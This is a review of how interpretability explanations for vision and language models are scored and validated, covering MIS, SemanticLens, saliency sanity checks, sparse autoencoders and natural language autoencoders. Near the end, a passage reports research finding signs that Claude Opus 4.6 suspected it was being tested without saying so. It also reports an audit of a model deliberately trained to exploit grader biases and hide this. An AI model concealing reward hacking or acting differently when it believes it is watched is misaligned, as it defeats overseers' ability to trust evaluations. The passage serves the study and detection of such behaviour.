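The first bracket depends only on the strongly activating photographs and the second only on the weakly activating ones. Suppose the strongly activating set is uninformative, so the first bracket is zero, but the weakly activating set is full of corn. If the wrong photograph also shows corn, its similarity to that set might be 0.7, while the right one's is 0.2. Then $p = \sigma(6 \times 0.5)$, or about 0.95, although nothing in the pictures shows what activates the unit.

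This is the same elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues found people using. Copying it makes MIS a better predictor of human scores on this task, but a worse measure of understanding. The units of an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of them depended on colour.

The main results also use photographs that produce each unit's most extreme responses, so a high MIS doesn't guarantee that anyone could predict the unit's response to a less extreme photograph.

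### Scoring clarity directly

SemanticLens, a set of tools by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, doesn't simulate the prediction task. It scores the natural examples themselves. A general-purpose vision model, such as CLIP or DINOv2, turns each of a unit's $n$ examples into a list of numbers $v_i$. The unit's clarity is the average similarity between all pairs:

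$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Suppose a unit's ten examples are five dogs and five cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between groups. The unit's clarity would be 0.41, but ten photographs that are all moderately alike could have the same clarity. To tell the two cases apart, SemanticLens splits the examples into two clusters and measures how different the clusters are on average. This second score, polysemanticity, would be about 0.88 for the dogs and cars and 0.22 for the moderately similar photographs.

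Dreyer and colleagues compared the scores with the judgments of people recruited online. Some rated how easy it was to see a common theme in a set of examples. Others said how many themes they saw, or looked at three sets and picked the one from a different unit. The correlation between the scores and people's answers was above 0.74.

These correlations are based on 218 of the 306 sets of results. The researchers excluded the rest, mostly because the participants did badly on questions with a known answer. That is reasonable for online workers, who are often in a hurry. But in the task with three sets, the researchers also excluded people who did not become less confident, as expected, when the sets looked more alike. This may have made the remaining judgments more orderly than those of typical viewers, and so easier for a program to match.

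In the same task, the vision models picked out the odd set more than 97 per cent of the time, compared with 85.6 per cent for people. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures may be more reliable than people. This helps in finding out which photographs belong together, but it's a problem when estimating what people can understand, because the program can find a theme that people miss. Asking people how confident they were, or how similar the sets looked, identified the comparisons they found hard better than the computed similarity did.

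MIS and SemanticLens also give different impressions of which networks are easiest to interpret. Across the 835 networks, better classifiers tended to have lower MIS (correlation −0.54), and GoogLeNet, one of the older networks, scored highest. Using SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues found clearer units in a more extensively trained ResNet50 than in the standard one, and lower interpretability in smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Both results could be right, because they examined only the second-to-last layer, while MIS averaged over nearly all layers. But a researcher who used only one of these scores might draw a general conclusion that the other would not support.

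### Disagreement over visualizations

Researchers have also used automatic scores to compare ways of making visualizations. Görgün and colleagues scored images of ImageNet classes with FID and had CLIP choose the class name that fitted each image best. Their version of FID uses activations from near the end of an ordinary classifier instead of Inception, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the MACO study. These are the results for ResNet50:

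| Images | FID (lower is better) | Correctly named by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| MACO | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| Older visualizations | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.1% |

DeepInversion has a better FID than VITAL, but CLIP correctly classified fewer than half as many of DeepInversion's images. People were also better at naming VITAL's images without a hint. Elsewhere in the study, CLIP correctly classified more of MACO's images than of the older method's for all five networks, but the older method had the better FID for three of them.

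An image can be easy to name without being realistic. For one of the transformers, CLIP named 68.2 per cent of VITAL's images, compared with 64.8 per cent of the real photographs, possibly because a visualization shows the typical parts of an object with less clutter than a photograph does.

Zhou and colleagues used two image quality scores on visualizations of 100 randomly chosen features, together with ratings of clarity from four people and two AI models:

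| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Higher is better in every column. QualiCLIP puts MACO above DiffExplainer, NRQM puts DiffExplainer far above MACO, and people rated the two almost the same. (In their text, Zhou and colleagues describe their own method's NRQM as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, which doesn't match their table.)

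NRQM also does not reflect the difference that people did see. It gives DiffExplainer and Zhou and colleagues' method nearly equal scores, although people rated the latter almost a full point higher on a four-point scale. The human ratings and the automatic scores agree only that Zhou and colleagues' method comes first, and its margin on NRQM is just 0.04.

The disagreement between NRQM and QualiCLIP can reverse on single features. On a feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, NRQM gave MACO 8.16 and DiffExplainer 3.89, while QualiCLIP rated DiffExplainer slightly higher. A comparison using only that feature would reverse both metrics' average rankings.

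### From distorted photographs to explanations

A score that works well on distorted photographs can fail on visualizations because it measures the wrong property. BRISQUE and NIQE measure texture, using pixel values normalised within windows a few pixels wide. Suppose someone cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a dog into 16 square tiles and shuffles them. With a window 7 pixels wide, only pixels within 3 pixels of a cut have changed surroundings, so about 85 per cent of the pixels keep the same normalised value. Both scores would change much less than a viewer's ability to recognise the dog.

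The reverse can happen too. A score that expects photographic texture could mark down VITAL's painting-like images, although people can tell what they show.

Visualizations also have faults that photographs rarely have. Blur and compression damage a picture that originally made sense, whereas a visualization can be perfectly sharp and still contain twelve eyes. The human data behind the scores include few such images, so there is little reason to expect the scores to penalise them correctly. Newer scores share this limitation. Seidler and colleagues tested their metric mainly on four collections of human judgments about altered versions of reference images.

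Even so, a score can work outside the setting it was developed for. DreamSim was trained on people's choices about generated images, which have nothing to do with a network's units, yet it predicts very well how people perform on the forced-choice task. A direct test against human results on explanations showed this, and also showed that LPIPS was much less suitable. QualiCLIP and NRQM would need a similar test, and the average ratings in Zhou and colleagues' study give little reason to expect NRQM to do well.

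### Optimising the score

An accurate score can become less accurate once researchers select for it. Zimmermann and colleagues would like a version of MIS that could be used directly in training to make networks more interpretable. They also warn that researchers may end up with networks that "ace our metric" but that people still can't understand, and that mistaking these networks for transparent ones could be dangerous.

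Their own data show how optimising for the score could go wrong. They tracked a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training images. Its average MIS rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. A researcher who kept the version with the highest score would keep one that had barely started to learn. The researchers suspect that units respond to colours and simple shapes early in training and to more complex patterns later. If so, the early units are easy to understand, but the network still classifies images poorly at that stage.

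Sparse autoencoders raise a similar issue. In one ResNet-50 layer, the original units had an average MIS of 0.854, and the features of an autoencoder ten times as wide reached 0.922. The gain is useful only if the autoencoder preserves what the network does. An autoencoder could score well by keeping the patterns that are easy to interpret and discarding the rest, so researchers have to separately measure what it discards.

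Dreyer and colleagues used their scores to compare ways of training networks. One of these, dropout, switches off randomly chosen units during training, and it raised clarity in a network called VGG-13. For example, one unit had responded to both sunsets and feathers, but its closest counterpart in the network trained with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers. The example is convincing, but the general claim that dropout makes units easier to understand depends on the scores. If dropout mainly produced units whose examples DINOv2 represents as similar, clarity would rise even if people found the units no easier to predict.

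When a method optimizes nearly the same quantity that a score measures, a good score is partly a result of that overlap. VITAL and FID both compare distributions of activations, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is "aligned with our objective". DeepInversion also matches such statistics, and it was the only method with a better FID than VITAL. CLIP's answers are better evidence for VITAL because the method doesn't use CLIP. They wouldn't have that advantage for a later method that used CLIP to guide its images.

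Optimising pixels against a learned score could also raise the score without making the image look any different to people. These scores are themselves neural networks, and Seidler and colleagues note that imperceptible changes can affect them. A program searching for high-scoring images could find such changes, just as unconstrained feature visualization finds noise that activates a unit.

### AI models as raters

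A general-purpose AI model can follow the same written instructions as a human rater, so it seems less likely than a fixed formula to measure the wrong thing. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite did the same describing and rating task as the human raters. GPT-5.4's average was within 0.2 of the human average for all three methods. Gemini's average for MACO was 0.65 above the human average, so using Gemini alone would have shown a clear advantage for MACO over DiffExplainer that the human ratings didn't show.

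Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may match people more closely. But a close match between averages is weak evidence that a model agrees with people about individual features. If people give one feature a 1 and another a 3, and a model gives the first a 3 and the second a 1, the averages are identical but the model is wrong about both features. Researchers who want an AI rater to judge single features should compare its scores with people's scores feature by feature. They should also use more than four people, whose disagreements with each other limit how closely any model can match them.

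AI raters can also make an explanation look more widely understood than it is. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement among six raters, two of them AI models, by converting their descriptions into numbers with CLIP and computing how much those numbers varied. If models trained on similar data tend to describe an odd picture in the same words, their agreement will lower the variation without showing that people would see the same thing.

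Suppose, though, that an AI model predicted human ratings of clarity very well. It would still be uncertain whether the model could identify explanations that help people predict a unit. If the model's scores correlate with human ratings at $a$, and human ratings correlate with people's success at prediction at $b$, then the correlation $r$ between the model's scores and success at prediction can lie anywhere in the range

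$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, that range runs from −0.12 to 0.92. The model could be an excellent guide to what helps people or useless, and comparing it with more ratings would not show which. The correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if $a^2 + b^2$ is greater than 1, which for $a = 0.8$ requires $b$ to be above 0.6.

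This is why the evidence for MIS is stronger than the evidence for SemanticLens's clarity score or for AI raters. Zimmermann and colleagues compared MIS with how often people correctly predicted a unit's response, so they didn't have to assume that people predict better when they rate a unit as clear. Researchers could validate an AI rater by checking whether people make better predictions about the units it rates as clear. The test would need photographs that people can't sort by elimination. Otherwise, an AI rater could do well just by recognising an object such as corn, as MIS can.

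## How an explanation can look clear and say nothing true about the network

A person or program that judged clarity perfectly would still approve some explanations that have nothing to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrated this with an edge detector, a simple program that marks where brightness changes sharply in a photograph. It needs no training and doesn't use a classifier, yet its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps that researchers use to explain classifiers. A bird classifier could sensibly rely on a bird's outline, so a viewer who sees the outline will easily accept it as the reason for the classifier's answer.

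### Pictures that come from the input

The heatmaps most like the edge detector's output came from guided backpropagation and its variants. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects a score, as feature visualization does, but it changes one rule. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU was active for this photograph. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative signal:

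$$R_{\text{below}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{above}} & \text{if } a > 0 \text{ and } R_{\text{above}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the ReLU's activation, $R_{\text{above}}$ is the signal that reaches it from the layer above, and $R_{\text{below}}$ is the signal it passes on towards the pixels.

This extra rule makes the picture cleaner but also makes it partly a copy of the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel proved a version of this in 2018. Adebayo and colleagues summarise the result as showing that guided backpropagation partly recovers its input, and that under certain conditions it does so even when the network's weights are random.

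The first layer shows why. Each filter there is a small pattern $w$, which is active on a patch of the photograph $x$ when $w \cdot x > 0$, meaning that the two are somewhat alike. Guided backpropagation lets only positive signals through, so the map it draws over the patch is a sum of the active filters, all with positive weights. If the filters are random, with every pixel drawn from the same bell curve, the average active filter is

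$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \mid w \cdot x > 0\big] = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

which is the patch itself with its contrast changed. In every direction perpendicular to $x$, the active filters are as often positive as negative, so they cancel. Along $x$ they are all positive, so they add up. Ordinary backpropagation gives the filters a mixture of positive and negative weights, and in a random network the sum is mostly noise.

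Even ordinary gradients can trace edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Take a single row of pixels and a filter with the arbitrary values −1, 0.5 and 0.4. Where the row is uniform, the filter's output is −0.1 times the brightness, so the ReLU is inactive. It is active only where the brightness jumps:

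| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gradient marks the edge, although the filter has never learned anything.

Adebayo and colleagues tested which heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the top layer down, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Maps from ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM did, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random.

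A second test used networks trained to memorise handwritten digits with shuffled labels. The networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

Two other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values or do something similar. In their maps, people could still make out a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero almost at once for signed values. A digit on a black background shows how this can happen. The background pixels are 0, so multiplying them by any gradient gives 0, and the map is blank outside the digit. The network affects only the signs and sizes of the values inside that shape, which viewers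 can easily overlook.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the randomised-weight test by showing that its results depend on the images. If every image contains one object, a correct map and a meaningless one may both cover that object. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can show which object matters. However, the maps look so convincing because of the fine detail within the object, and a random network can also produce that detail, so the result doesn't show that the detail reflects what the network learned.

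A method can pass the test without showing what the model sees. A program that used the weights only to choose a pattern of random speckles would pass, because it would produce a completely different map for every network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents passing as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its own maps changed a great deal when the weights were random, and takes this to suggest that the marked regions are what the model sees, which is too strong a conclusion.

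### Scores that don't affect the decision

A map can depend on the network's weights and still show something that has no effect on its answer. Srinivas and Fleuret made this argument in 2021 about a classifier's logits, its raw scores for the classes. A function called softmax turns the logits $f_i(x)$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Now add the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every logit. Each term gains a factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels:

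$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = p_i$$

The probabilities are the same for every image, but the gradient of each logit is now $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$.

Consider a classifier that tells cats from dogs in images of two pixels, with logits $2x_1$ for cat and $-2x_1$ for dog, and let $g(x) = 10x_2$. For an image with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.3$:

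| | Without $g$ | With $g$ | With $g$, and $x_2$ raised to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Dog logit | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability of cat | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of cat logit | (2, 0) | (2, 10) | (2, 10) |

With $g$ included, a gradient map shows the second pixel as five times as important as the first, although changing the second pixel never changes the answer. Almost any function could serve as $g$. If $g$ multiplied each pixel by the brightness of the corresponding pixel in a portrait, and by a large enough constant, the gradient map for every photograph would look like the portrait.

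Ordinary training on labels compares the network's probabilities with the right answers, so it neither encourages nor discourages such a function. Other parts of training, such as penalties on large weights, may keep it small. The algebra shows that a clear map can be irrelevant to the decision, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real networks.

Feature visualization of an output unit has the same weakness. Gradient ascent on the cat logit would mostly brighten the second pixel, so the logit would rise much faster than the probability of "cat" changed.

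In this case there is an easy remedy, which is to explain a quantity that the decision depends on. The difference between the two logits has a gradient of (4, 0). So does any other quantity in which $g$ cancels, up to scale. For the logarithm of a probability,

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

which comes to about (0.48, 0) for cat in the example, with or without $g$.

### Units that never respond to a photograph

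A unit inside a network can also be irrelevant simply because it does not activate. Geirhos and colleagues searched for silent channels, which have an activation of zero for every image in the ImageNet training set, and also counted silent neurons.

| Network | Silent channels | Silent neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 (0.20%) | 4.36% |
| ResNet-50 | 156 (0.69%) | 2.28% |
| ResNet-152 | 433 (0.60%) | 3.18% |
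| GoogLeNet | 0 | 11 neurons in total |

Visualizations of five randomly chosen silent channels from one layer of ResNet-50 had no obvious differences from those of five ordinary channels in the same layer.

A picture of a silent channel isn't exactly false, because the optimiser may well have found an image that activates the channel. But the picture doesn't show that the channel contributed nothing when the network classified any of its training photographs. Fewer than one channel in a hundred is silent in these networks, so most visualizations don't have this fault. It is also easy to detect, because anyone who looked for natural examples of a silent channel would find an activation of zero for every photograph.

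An active unit can also do something other than its picture suggests, and this is harder to notice. Geirhos and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, in which Lehky and Sejnowski studied units that seemed to detect edges, based on the inputs they responded to. From the units' outgoing connections, they found that the units helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. A feature visualization depends only on what leads into a unit, so it can't distinguish these two roles.

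These faults arise in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately alter a network so that its visualizations show unrelated pictures while its accuracy hardly changes. This possibility matters to anyone inspecting a network that somebody else trained.

### Meaning that comes from the data

Sometimes an active feature has a clear and accurate description, but its meaning comes from the data rather than from anything the network learned. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained them on copies with random weights, which can't produce sensible text.

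To score a feature, an AI model first wrote a description of it from the passages that activated it most. The same model was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked words activate the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. Heap and colleagues tested 100 features from each autoencoder.

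In the largest model, the results for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers for every word, so a word's input was different each time it appeared. The model's features scored close to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect a lack of structure, but it found plenty of structure in the random networks, which had learned nothing.

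The structure comes from the text. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a fixed list of numbers. A passage contains only a few of the many possible words, so one can write its representation as $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

with exactly the same $z$. A random layer scrambles the directions but leaves the sparse pattern intact for an autoencoder to find. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues found that these may even make the pattern sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

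One feature from an untrained Pythia responded to the word "trainers". Its top examples included trainers at a tennis club, machines for practising medical tasks, and running shoes. An AI model's description of the feature began with "nouns denoting people who train others". The shared word made the feature easy to interpret, but the AI model added a meaning that the untrained network could not represent. Something similar probably explains why an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance on MIS.

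Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on word $w$. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features with high entropy still had accurate descriptions. Features of random models stayed tied to one or a few words. The difference was there, but the average score didn't reveal it.

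Earlier studies had also found differences. Heap and colleagues cite one in which similar scores separated trained from random single-layer models, and their own scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models were relatively low. In another study, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. This fits Heap and colleagues' account, because a random network can preserve what is already in its input. A chess concept such as a fork isn't present in the record of moves the way a word is present in a sentence, so a random network can't be expected to work it out.

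In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment by keeping a trained language model, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and freezing parts of the autoencoder at or near random values.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
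| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders still learned their remaining parts from the data. In one version, the feature directions could also move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can still learn a great deal under this limit, because it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

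This ambiguity doesn't arise in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where the true features are known. They mixed 3,200 features, some far more common than others, into lists of 100 numbers. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation but missed most of the true features. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

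### Fluent text

Fluent text can mislead people just as a natural-looking picture can. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

A recent method produces such text directly from a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied it to several of the Claude models made by their company, Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer turns a list of activations $h$ into a few short paragraphs $z$, and the reconstructor turns those paragraphs back into activations, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Training rewards the verbalizer with

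$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

This formula does not depend on whether the text is true, or even readable. Two texts that lead the reconstructor to the same activations earn the same reward, even if one is true and the other false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in early runs, the verbalizer's text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. They prevented this by first training both parts of the system on summaries written by Claude, then penalising the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. These steps act much like an image prior. They make the text read as if a person wrote it, so its fluency is not evidence that it describes the activations correctly.

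Šekrst and Geld base their critique on this point. They imagine a text stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does, but the reconstruction may not depend on the second half. If the verbalizer replaced that half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, it would be penalized only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

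The evidence from Anthropic partly supports this. The trained verbalizers' explanations contained many false claims about the text the model had just processed, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests that truth helps reconstruction. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that claims help reconstruction by being close to the subject, and that true claims tend to be closest. This would also explain the flat error rate, which is hard to understand if training rewarded truth itself.

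*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more direct test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another whose preliminary training used false summaries they had asked Claude to write.

| Preliminary summaries | Share of variation reconstructed | Claims judged true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
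| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though nearly everything in its explanations was false. This was partly because Claude still quoted the last word of each passage correctly when told to write only falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67, so most of the text contributed little to the reconstruction.

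This was a small model with little training data, and even its normal version was far less accurate than Anthropic's. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a passage were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent about details. The Opus autoencoder's reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than either Qwen autoencoder's, so the autoencoder with the higher score isn't always the more truthful one.

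Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for recurring themes and then checking those themes by other means, and their best results come from those checks. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found faulty examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

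The researchers also tested some texts by intervention. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the text described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the text to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model's line changed to match about half the time. This is much better evidence than fluency or a reconstruction score, because the model could have kept writing about rabbits.

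### What controls can catch

Researchers discovered all of these failures by running controls, so defenders of these methods can reply that researchers should run them routinely. This is mostly right, but each control rules out a different failure.

Researchers can test whether an explanation depends on learning by applying the same method to a network with randomised weights. If this produces an equally clear picture or an equally high score, the clarity can come from the input, the architecture or the data, and is not evidence of anything the network learned. The explanation might still be true, because a feature in a random network can be correctly described as "responds to the word *papers*".

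Researchers can use inactive units to test whether a clear picture is evidence that a unit takes part in processing photographs. They can mix visualizations of inactive units with those of active ones and ask people to rate their clarity. If the inactive units get equally good ratings, the ratings can't show that a unit is in use. Measuring a unit's activation on a large set of photographs shows directly whether it is active.

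An intervention tests whether what an explanation describes affects the network's output. Researchers change a pixel, an activation or a whole unit and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

| Failure | Randomised network | Activation on photographs | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation copies the photograph | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if researchers alter the marked details |
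| A function shared by all logits | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| A silent channel | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Word features in a random transformer | Catches it | Misses it | May miss it |
| A false explanation in fluent text | Untested | Misses it | Catches it if the explanation makes a specific prediction |

Interventions catch the most false explanations, but they need controls too, because a large enough change to a model's activations in any direction will change what it does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered Opus 4.6's activations to make it treat a reward as a penalty, they also tried a random change, which worked less well. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders were as good as trained ones for editing a model's behaviour. A successful edit shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the network uses that direction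 as a separate component.

An intervention can also confirm that a state matters without showing how to describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their texts to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They also became more common when the researchers pushed the activations towards awareness of being tested, and less common when they pushed them away from it. Šekrst and Geld object that a state which only registers that a prompt looks artificial would behave in the same way. One way to separate the two possibilities would be to use genuine requests written in the stilted format of an exam.

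Nobody has an independent record of a model's suspicions or hidden aims to compare with an explanation of them. Anthropic's researchers created one by using a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. AI agents that investigated the model with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of its behavior without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The test was fair because the right answer was known and the agents could have missed it. But the model had learned about the biases from documents that described them, so its aim may be easier to put into words than one that no document described.

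## Whether people know when they have understood

Someone who accepts a clear but empty explanation will usually feel that they have understood the network, so researchers cannot skip the prediction tests and just ask people whether they understand.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding. Understanding is an ability to control something, predict it, or work out what would have happened if circumstances had been different. The sense of understanding is a feeling of confidence that often accompanies this ability but can also occur without it. People use this feeling to judge when they know enough to stop looking, so a false sense of understanding can end a search too early. A researcher who saw the first picture of unit 143, thought "dog's head" and moved on to the next unit would have missed the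 spoon.

### Explaining how a zip works

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge the depth of their own understanding (described in Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*). Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way.

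According to Ylikoski, the ratings dropped sharply over these stages, and many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. The later ratings were about what participants had known at the start, so by lowering them, people were admitting that their first rating had been too high. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49, which means the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random rating from before the explanations would be higher than a random one from afterwards about 64 per cent of the time.

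People were much better at rating their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that they don't overrate everything they know.

Keil suggested several causes, and some apply to pictures of units. People confuse what they know with what they can see in an object in front of them. Someone looking at nine photographs may feel that they know what a unit responds to, but would struggle to say it once the photographs were gone. People also mistake understanding at one level for understanding at the levels below. A person who can name a car's brakes and say what they do may feel that they know how brakes work, and a person who can call a unit a fur detector may feel that they know how the network detects fur.

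*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another reading of the result, that people may answer an easier question than the researcher intended. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works, so a high first rating could partly reflect knowing how to use the device. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People may therefore lower their rating for zips without discovering a gap in their knowledge of zips, perhaps because trying to explain anything difficult reminds them how much an explanation requires.

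### Explaining a loan model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to explanations of an AI model. Their participants played private lenders on a website where a model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model used seven facts about the borrower, such as education and number of dependents. Its explanations were Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts that went into it:

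$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted risk, $\phi_0$ is the average risk (32 per cent in this case), and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of fact $i$. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

Shapley values are easy to read but don't show how the facts interact. Suppose a model adds 40 points of risk to borrowers who are both self-employed and rural, and nothing to anyone else. When a borrower who is both is compared with one who is neither, the Shapley values give 20 points to each fact. A reader who sees "self-employed: +20" will wrongly expect a self-employed borrower in a city to have a higher risk too.

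Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. They explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote down how the model worked, predicted its output in eight questions, and then saw how many they had got right. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the facts and 7 meant also knowing how they interact. The online participants gave an extra rating at the start, after seeing the model's predictions without explanations.

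| Average rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. The explanations had made the online participants feel they understood more, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any.

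Writing an account significantly lowered the ratings only in the moderated study, where people spent longer on it. Online participants spent less time on every stage and did worse on the test, but were more confident in their answers. Taking the test didn't significantly change the ratings in either group. People could get most of the questions wrong and still feel they understood the model, until they saw the right answers.

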